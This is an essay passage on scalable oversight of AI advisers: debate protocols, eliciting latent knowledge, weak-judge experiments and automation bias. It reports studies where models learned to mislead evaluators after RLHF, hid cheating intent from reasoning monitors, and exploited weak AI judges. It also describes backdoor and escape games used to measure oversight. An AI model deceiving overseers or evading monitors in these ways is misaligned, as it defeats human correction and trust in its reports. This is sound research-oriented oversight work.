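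The cattle forecast could easily have this form. It might combine 1,000 estimates of how often animals, vehicles and people move between farms, three of which are badly wrong. The opponent notices that the forecast does not fit last month's infections but cannot tell which estimates are wrong. If the official checks 50 estimates, the chance of finding any of the three bad ones is about 14%. A dishonest opponent could also attack a sound forecast by insisting that it contains an error somewhere, and the official would struggle to tell the two situations apart.

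Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a debate if the argument is short enough to search for errors, or robust enough to hold despite a few. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

### Two attempts at a repair

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offers one response, a debate in which one side writes out every step of its reasoning and the other points to a step it thinks is wrong. Because each step is simple enough to check, the honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of steps a human must judge stays the same however long the argument is. A lawyer reviewing a contract written by an AI system might have to judge only a few sentences, whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand.

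The judge has very little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that for a calculation with $s$ elementary steps the judge needs at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits of information. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. Twenty identify the disputed step, and the other three give its result and its two inputs.

Writing out all the steps of an argument in a form that people can judge is difficult. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be impossibly long even when the AI system's own version is short. Similarly, an experienced vet may recognise a disease at a glance but need many pages to justify the diagnosis to someone with no veterinary training.

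Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep debates short by changing the opponent's job. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw and only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true:

1. The first system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its case into smaller claims.
2. The second, the estimator, gives a probability for each claim.
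3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and states whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a human can judge.

The prover earns points for correctly identifying the estimator's mistakes, in proportion to their size. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which, so the estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Any claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the estimate is off by about one percentage point. The prover therefore earns almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

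Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can avoid losing on average to a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable. This means that if each part is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is fairly small. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do so has a $\rho$ of 4, while a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has a $\rho$ of 100.

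When the only available arguments are unstable, this method rejects true conclusions along with false ones. This makes it safer but raises the false-refusal rate. An argument for ring vaccination based on the results of 20 similar outbreaks might pass, while one that needed 100 separate arrangements to go right would probably fail even if they were all in order.

The first version of the theorem defined stability wrongly, and a revision dated July 2026 corrects the error. The guarantee also concerns averages. It implies that the rewards push systems in training towards correct answers, but the judge may still side with the wrong system in a particular debate. This matters to the official, who has only one outbreak to decide about.

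### Correct verdicts and selective truths

Even a debater that always argues for the correct answer has some freedom in how it argues. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) model this freedom in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their model, a debater reports a series of probabilities, and the judge accepts them if they are close enough to the truth, so the debater can shift each one slightly without risking a loss. Over many rounds, these shifts can convey a good deal about a matter the judge never asked about.

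In the cattle debate, the first system might be able to win with either of two true facts, one about vaccine stocks and the other about poor hygiene on small farms. If it cited hygiene, the official would still decide correctly about vaccination but might be less generous when the ministry later discussed compensation. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example influenced the verdict by choosing the evidence, whereas this system's choice would influence the next decision. Holland and colleagues propose having the opponent look for shifts that persist over several rounds, which reduces the debater's freedom but does not remove it.

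### When the system has information that no one can observe

Debate can also fail because the official has no fact to check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the standard account of this problem, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted pictures look good. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. To predict the picture correctly, the system must have represented the theft somewhere in its calculations, but the people see only a diamond.

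The obvious solution is to train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The trainers can reward correct answers only when they know what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two ways a system could do well in this training. A "direct translator" reports what its own model of the world represents. A "human simulator" predicts what a person looking at the evidence would believe and gives that as its answer.

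Suppose a plan for the cattle outbreak reduces recorded cases by discouraging farmers from reporting sick animals. The table shows how the two kinds of system would answer the question "Will fewer cattle be sick?"

| Plan | Recorded cases | Sick cattle | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the disease | Fall | Fall | Yes | Yes |
| Hides cases in a way officials notice | Fall | Rise | No | No |
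| Hides cases in a way officials miss | Fall | Rise | No | Yes |

Training can use only the first two rows, because the third consists of cases that officials get wrong. Both systems answer perfectly in the first two, so the ministry cannot tell from the results which kind it has. If officials make some mistakes in the training examples, the human simulator will score better, because it reproduces them.

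More field inspectors would help, but a system that searches for plans whose results look good may find one that looks good to the inspectors too. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but don't want safety to depend on people always adding enough of them.

Attempts to train the direct translator have run into similar trouble. One proposal was to reward systems whose answers vary more, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the evidence looks the same. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a system could earn this reward by choosing at random among explanations that fit the evidence. The centre's later work, introduced in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is aimed at detecting when a system predicts a normal picture for an abnormal reason.

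A debate might still expose the flaw in the cattle plan, because the opponent could point out that the plan fines farmers who report sick animals, and the official could read that clause. This works when the relevant information can be turned into an argument that ends in something a person can check. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge from step-by-step reasoning and knowledge from patterns in large amounts of data, and debate is designed for the first kind. If a system's warning of a nuclear attack rested on subtle patterns in radio traffic, the debaters might not be able to explain them in steps an officer could check.

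### Whether human judges will still add anything

Suppose AI systems become better than people even at judging the final steps. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied an early form of this. They asked people and an AI system to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

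The kind of help people received made a large difference. When they saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they followed the AI too often when it was wrong. When they saw only its search results and quotations from sources, they improved where the AI was right and did no worse where it was wrong, and the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. An official might therefore do better to read the system's evidence before its recommendation, or without the recommendation.

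Once the raters had gained experience, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's verdicts, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. Jain and colleagues call the right combination of human and AI a "moving target". They also expect it to become harder to study, because researchers measure whether help works by using correct answers from experts, who will eventually be unable to supply them.

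They still give several reasons to keep people involved. Humans and AI may continue to make different mistakes, and a capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage its ratings. Their most durable argument is that humans are by definition more accurate about human preferences, and that an AI system cannot work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them.

"By definition" is slightly too strong, because people misjudge what they will want and regret their choices. But being better at forecasting does not give a system the authority to choose the ministry's aims. The official still needs honest forecasts to make that choice, so keeping a human for this reason does not remove the need for the other methods.

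### Which parts of a recommendation assistance can reach

The prospects differ a good deal between the parts of the recommendation on the official's screen.

| Part | Example | What assistance could do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Whether the vaccine is in date | Lead the official to the disputed fact |
| Calculations | Whether the doses cover the ring | Point to a wrong step, which the official or a proof checker can test |
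| Consistency | Whether the cost and infection forecasts assume the same number of vets | Expose the contradiction by cross-examination |
| Long-range forecasts | Infections at the end of the quarter | Test the assumptions and past accuracy, but not the outcome |
| Options never generated | A plan that is not on the list | Help only if a debater proposes it |

Two systems could agree on every fact the official can check and still disagree about whether farmers will obey a movement ban in its sixth week. The official could not settle that disagreement with a telephone call and would have to rely on the systems' track records.

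Debate may be better than the other methods at revealing missing options. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday, and the other can win by naming somewhere the judge would like better. An opponent in the cattle debate could likewise win by bringing back the fourth option that the first system discarded, provided the official could see that it was better. But if both systems learned from the same data to overlook the best plan, neither will mention it, and the official could settle every disputed fact correctly without ever seeing that plan.

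## Experiments on weaker judges checking stronger advisers

The case for assistance assumes that a judge who could not find the right answer can still recognise it when an adviser argues for it. Researchers test this with questions whose answers they know. They give the adviser an advantage over the judge, have the adviser argue for a right or wrong answer, and count how often the judge chooses the right one.

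In some experiments the adviser has information the judge lacks, such as a document the judge can't read. In others the adviser has more skill, for example in mathematics. The difference matters because a judge who lacks skill may read the relevant passage and still not understand what it implies.

### Debates about a hidden text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges hard questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Each question had two possible answers, and two debaters who had read the story each argued for one. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could support their claims with short quotations that the software marked as genuine. For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

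Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with AI debaters. They also measured how judges did with only the question and the two answers.

| Study | Advisers | Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Human | Human | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | Human | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
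| Khan and colleagues | AI | Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Guessing would get 50% of the questions right. People who can read the stories without a time limit get roughly 90% right, so debate brought the human judges most of the way to that accuracy. In the debates between humans, the judges had seen on average 3.5% of the story.

The experiments with one adviser are closer to the agriculture official's situation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same situation, because nobody argues for the other side. Dishonest human advisers deceived the judges 40% of the time. Since about half the advisers were dishonest, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% implies that they wrongly rejected roughly 12% of the honest ones.

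In the earlier model of 1,000 recommendations, a catch rate of 60% and a false-refusal rate of 12% would give a total of about 671, compared with 490 from approving everything. But these judges knew that half the advisers were lying. An official whose system is right 99% of the time has much less reason to be suspicious and would probably catch fewer bad recommendations.

Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, for example by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and letting another model pick the best. With AI judges, this raised accuracy in debates but lowered it with a single adviser. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern with human judges. When skilled humans argued in place of GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates but fell from 80% to 74% with one adviser. In about half of the errors with a single human adviser, the adviser was dishonest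 and the judge failed to get the key evidence out of them. A ministry that buys a more persuasive system without adding an opponent to argue against it may therefore find it harder to catch mistakes.

In both studies, the debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to the text, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. The judges could understand a short story as well as the debaters could, once they saw the relevant passage. They also had software, independent of the debaters, that checked the quotations. Khan and colleagues think that without this check, a debater could have invented a story in which the wrong answer was right.

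### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions. Some again depended on an article hidden from the judge. The rest, which included mathematics and logic, gave the judge the same information as the debaters, so the gap between them was in skill. Weaker AI models stood in for human judges, and the most important baseline was how well these models answered alone.

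Debate beat that baseline when the article was hidden, but had little or no advantage on the other questions. It beat a single adviser on every kind of task, but Kenton and colleagues consider this a weak test because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

In another version of the experiment, the adviser chose which answer to defend, which is more like ordinary advice. The judge was equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen correctly or not. A reviewer like that refuses good and bad recommendations equally often, and so does no better than someone who refuses at random. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often and accepted right ones only slightly less often.

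Human judges might do better than AI ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims. The judges knew less than the debaters, but no text was hidden from them.

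Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while those who questioned a single adviser did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Carro and colleagues regard the result as support for debate, and it is the best recent evidence that debate can help people who lack expertise. But the improvement is less impressive than it first appears, because the experimenters had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject, and the debate group began below 50%. Dropping that belief and guessing at random would have brought judges to 50%, which is over half of the improvement. The final 57.6% is also far below the 88% that human judges achieved with hidden stories.

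Two findings could help a ministry that wanted to use debates. Confident judges were right more often, with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 answering correctly, compared with 61.3% of all judges who read debates. Combining independent votes also helped, with groups improving from 43.1% to 62.5%, but letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. A ministry might do better to poll five officials separately than to put them in a meeting.

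Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one, while the reverse was true in panels of different models.

Debate also did little for people who could look things up. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters could search the web, and some of them saw two AI reports arguing for opposite verdicts. The reports didn't help when the AI's own verdict was right or hurt when it was wrong, and the raters may have ignored them. Jain and colleagues also describe an earlier test of CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' work. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than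 the model alone.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. They could not read the scientific articles that the debaters cited, so any benefit from debate probably came partly from better access to information. Overall, the evidence for debate is strong where an opponent can reveal something the judge would understand at once, and much weaker where the judge has to follow difficult reasoning.

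### How success falls as the gap grows

The official's adviser may be much further ahead than the models in these experiments. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap widens. AI models played both the overseer and the system it was overseeing, so the gap was one of skill. They played four games:

- **Debate:** a judge reads two opposing arguments and picks the correct side.
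- **Mafia:** five players try to identify a hidden enemy among them.
- **Backdoor code:** an auditor looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program.
- **Wargames:** a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario.

Engels and colleagues rated general ability on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

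$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A player rated 400 points below their opponent wins about 9% of the time. General ability does not help equally in every game, so Engels and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each role in each game.

The researchers then calculated how often oversight would succeed with a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. The chain works only if every check succeeds. If each of three checks succeeded 80% of the time, for instance, the chain would succeed only 51% of the time. With the best number of checks and a total gap of 400 points between the first model and the last, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoor code and 9.4% for wargames. All four rates were lower for stronger systems.

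Debate's lead is partly due to luck, since a judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time. Another encouraging result was that more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading the judge. Stronger models did win the backdoor game more often, but mainly because more of their sabotaged programs worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to go undetected than those of weaker models.

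These figures are extrapolations from games between older models, and people may behave differently. The debate estimate also assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other. The figures still show how a check that works against a slightly better adviser can fail against a much better one, even when the overseer makes no unusual mistakes.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Training alone can widen the gap between judge and adviser. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people approve of, or that another program predicts they would approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could still recognise a model's wrong answers after the model had been trained this way.

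One group of evaluators had three minutes to judge answers to questions about a long passage, which they could read. Another group had ten minutes to judge a computer program, and could run it and write their own tests. People without a time limit had established the correct answers, so the main obstacle was time. The baseline was the same model before RLHF. The table gives the evaluators' catch rate, the share of wrong answers they recognised as wrong.

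| Task | What training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted approval from people judging similar arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly any more accurate, but evaluators approved more of them. In the first case, evaluators' judgments were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

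Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The question-answering model learned to invent statistics, select quotations that supported its answer and keep its arguments consistent. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to use. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This supports the earlier argument that a flawed check becomes less reliable when a system searches for ways to pass it.

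Those models were small, but the problem persists. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on mathematics with a weaker AI judge quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate throughout training, but a critic whose training was badly balanced could also learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also supports using a critic when a weak AI judge grades a stronger model's answers.

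*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people had low confidence in their answer, AI arguments for false claims moved them as much as arguments for true ones. People who were already confident in the correct answer resisted false arguments better. But participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. An official would therefore be unwise to rely on their own confidence to protect them from bad advice.

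Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it may not help an approver spot a trick either. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model in training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intention but kept cheating.

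Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model had largely stopped cheating. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. A model's written reasons are more trustworthy when it hasn't been rewarded or punished for them, but an official usually can't tell whether it has.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a much better kind of check. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains what they proved. It concerns two quantities that people can calculate from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows $a,b$ and $c,d$, they are

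$$\text{determinant}=ad-bc,\qquad \text{permanent}=ad+bc.$$

They look almost the same, but for large tables the permanent is far harder to calculate. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant of an $n\times n$ table grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about

$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

of them, for some positive constant $c$. This eventually exceeds every fixed power $n^k$, because $n^k=e^{k\log n}$ and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ grows faster than $k\log n$. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

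An internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, noted on 26 November that no mathematician had yet checked the whole proof by hand. People still had very good reason to believe it.

A proof in Lean breaks the argument into tiny steps. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from what came before by one of a fixed set of rules. For example, it accepts "B" if the proof has already established "A" and "if A, then B". The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, how persuasive the explanation is, or whether the idea seems strange. A person who can't follow the proof can run the kernel on their own computer. They have to trust that the kernel works,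 but it is the same short program for every proof, and specialists can read it or write a second checker to compare it with.

This works even for very long proofs. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need about 500 days to finish.

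The checking also exposed an error that human experts had missed. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a flaw in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification. They used a different argument to avoid it. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

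### What a person still has to judge

The kernel establishes that a formal statement follows from the rules, but a person must still check that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. If the Lean version of VP ≠ VNP had mistakenly defined a calculation as a series of additions, with no multiplications, it would be easy to prove that no such calculation gives the permanent. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not answer the question mathematicians were asking.

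For the classification of finite simple groups, this means checking a short statement and the definitions behind it. Van Doorn (2019) wrote such a statement in Lean in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, years before anyone had a formal proof. The theorem takes only a few lines to state. Every finite simple group belongs to one of three infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The definitions take more work, since a reader must check that each of the 26 is the right group. If someone defined one of the families so loosely that it included every finite group, the theorem would be trivially true.

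A reader also has to know what the proof assumes. Because van Doorn wanted only the statements, he allowed an extra assumption named "omitted", which lets a user declare any claim proved. With it, Lean would accept that 1 equals 2. Someone has to check for such assumptions, which is easy because Lean can list every assumption a theorem depends on.

These tasks take expertise, though far less than reading 43 million lines. A mathematician who could never have found the proof can check the definitions, perhaps in a few days, and everyone else can ask several mathematicians who do not work for the company. Computer-checked proofs are therefore the clearest example of how a weaker judge can check a stronger adviser. They also let a reviewer reject bad proofs without rejecting others just for being strange, which the official who rejected anything odd could not do.

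A war plan has no such checker, because nobody can write down in a formal language what makes it good, or derive its effects from agreed rules. A computer could confirm that the plan assigns no more than two warheads to each target and that enough aircraft are available, but not that the enemy would negotiate afterwards. Similarly, a program can check that an economic policy's tax forecast follows from its assumptions, but not how many people will work less or move abroad, because that depends on the people themselves.

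This method fits part of the agriculture official's problem. An AI system could prove a statement such as "if the disease spreads as the model assumes, ring vaccination leaves at most 40 farms infected." The official would no longer need to check the calculation and could spend the time on the assumptions. But most of the uncertainty is in the assumptions about how often farmers move cattle and whether they will obey a ban. A system that wrote both the assumptions and the proof could reach almost any conclusion by choosing assumptions that looked reasonable.

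### Teaching the judge

When no checker exists, a judge can sometimes learn enough to follow the adviser's reasoning. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from its internal calculations and chose chess positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and became better at solving them.

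The grandmasters could see the whole board, so the gap between them and AlphaZero was one of skill. The result suggests that humans can learn some of what a superhuman system has learned, even if no human had discovered it. But the study was small, its participants were exceptional, and it measured whether they could solve the positions. Catching AlphaZero's mistakes would be a harder test, and they might fail it even after learning to play more like AlphaZero.

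Practice can also help people with more ordinary abilities. The fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues went from 75.1% accuracy without assistance to 82.7% in a later round, when the same pool of raters had more experience. This closed more than half the gap between them and the AI, which was 87.7% accurate.

Teaching is likely to be slower and less reliable in policy than in chess. A grandmaster can play out a surprising move and see within minutes why it works, while an epidemiologist may see only a few serious outbreaks in a career. The ministry could let its epidemiologists practise on thousands of simulated outbreaks, but they would also learn the simulator's errors.

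## How people in practice treat recommendations they cannot check

Most people who approve a machine's recommendations have only their own judgment to rely on, without an opposing debater or proof checker, and they usually have other cases waiting. Their veto improves outcomes only if the recommendations they reject are the bad ones.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Much of the early research came from aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Some students also had a computer that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended a response. The gauges were always right, while the computer was very reliable but not perfect.

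Students who had the computer missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with about 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

The gauges were an independent source of information that every student could see. The officers who exposed NORAD's false alarms had compared two independent sources, but many of the students apparently stopped checking the gauges once a computer was doing it for them. An agriculture official who receives direct reports from field inspectors could easily fall into the same habit.

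Shaw and Nave, at the University of Pennsylvania, found something similar in a recent experiment with a chatbot. They gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Checking an answer takes only simple arithmetic.

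About two-thirds of the participants could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each time with a short explanation. People who consulted it overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Participants without ChatGPT solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Participants with ChatGPT were also more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong.

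These people had some discernment. In the model of 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them harmful, their two rates would give a total of about 519, slightly better than the 490 from approving everything. If only two of the 1,000 were harmful, the same rates would give about 845, worse than the 898 from approving everything. Real reviewers of a very reliable system might do worse still, because seeing far fewer mistakes would make them less suspicious.

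The result held when Shaw and Nave added time pressure, and when they paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. Across the three experiments, the 1,372 participants accepted the faulty answers 73.2% of the time, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

### When the person judges better, and when the machine does

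Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, its advice tended to improve their results, but when the AI was better, involving a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own.

An official who cannot evaluate a more capable system's recommendations is in the second situation. Two experiments on skin disease suggest how much a person can reduce accuracy there. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, chosen so that the AI classified 10 correctly. They also asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose a wider range of conditions. The table compares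 both experiments with Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 45.8% | About 50% | About 51% |
| Melanoma or mole, general public | 69.7% | 83.3% | 75.8% |
| Skin conditions, doctors' first diagnosis | 11.5% | About 79% | About 33% |

In both skin experiments, people would have done better by copying the AI every time. The doctors improved a lot with its help, but they must also have failed to adopt many of its correct diagnoses.

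Wrong advice from the AI hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. That may be partly true, since medical students doing the same task followed the AI more than the doctors did. But the doctors put the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases, so bad advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that experts can catch an AI's mistakes.

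Evidence from ordinary work is also discouraging in cases where the machine judges better than people do. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a study by Hoffman and colleagues of 15 service companies that tested job applicants. Managers could overrule the test's advice, and those who appeared to do so more often made worse hires on average. This is only a correlation, and those managers may have had harder jobs to fill.

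American bail judges can override an algorithm's recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated how well judges did when they overrode it. About 90% did worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to a single striking fact.

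A court that let all its judges override recommendations would make worse decisions on balance, but it could make better ones by giving that power only to the tenth of judges who use it well. It would have to identify those judges from their records, which requires many decisions whose outcomes somebody can check. A ministry that deals with one outbreak a year would never collect enough decisions to identify which officials use a veto well.

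People also reject advice for reasons that sound good but are unrelated to its quality. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which an AI system predicted from people's biographies whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants saw which words had led to each prediction. When the system highlighted words such as "he" and "she", participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it, because they suspected gender bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. The suspicion was reasonable, since a system that relies on such words may well be biased, but it did not help participants identify which predictions were wrong.

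People can discount mistaken recommendations when they have other information. The child-protection staff who gave less weight to mistaken risk scores also had the caller's allegations. But a recommendation can also bias people who would have judged fairly without it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), people who screened job applicants without AI chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When they worked with a simulated AI that favoured one group, they favoured the same group, in some conditions up to 90% of the time. Adding human reviewers would not have eliminated the AI's bias.

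Better advice may also make people less careful. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with professional recruiters, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), those who received higher-quality AI advice spent less time on each application and assessed applicants less accurately than those who received poorer advice. Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss with a well-informed subordinate predicts the loss of effort, but it does not predict the loss of accuracy because it assumes the boss reduces effort only when the boss benefits from doing so.

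### Explanations that make advice harder to refuse

Many systems explain their recommendations, partly so that people can notice bad ones. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested whether this works. They had 228 people, 72 of them experts, screen 48 proposals for improving access to health care, all real entries to a competition run by MIT Solve. One group had no AI help, another saw whether GPT-4 would pass or reject each proposal, and a third also saw GPT-4's written reasons.

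People with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. When the criterion was a matter of judgment, people who saw the AI's written reasons followed it 12 percentage points more often than people who saw only its verdict. The reasons made no significant difference when the criterion was factual. Experts were swayed about as much as everyone else.

Agreement would be welcome if it led to better decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the experiment, reports that both groups with AI help outperformed the group without it, but that written reasons brought no improvement over the bare verdict. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a still later version, which reports that only the bare verdicts improved decisions. People who read the reasons overrode fewer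 of the AI's mistakes and rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have kept.

The panel is a debatable standard because experts can also misjudge unusual ideas. But Xu and colleagues found an effect in the same direction among the general public, using cases with known diagnoses to check every answer. An AI prediction without an explanation raised people's accuracy by 8.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when the AI was wrong. With a written explanation from a language model, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss was 21.1.

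The written explanations still produced the larger average improvement, 7.7 points against 4.8, because the AI was right five times out of six. A clinic that only wanted more correct diagnoses would keep them. But they also made people worse at resisting the AI's mistakes, which a veto is meant to stop. On these figures, the clinic should remove the explanations if wrongly following the AI does at least four times as much harm as wrongly rejecting its advice.

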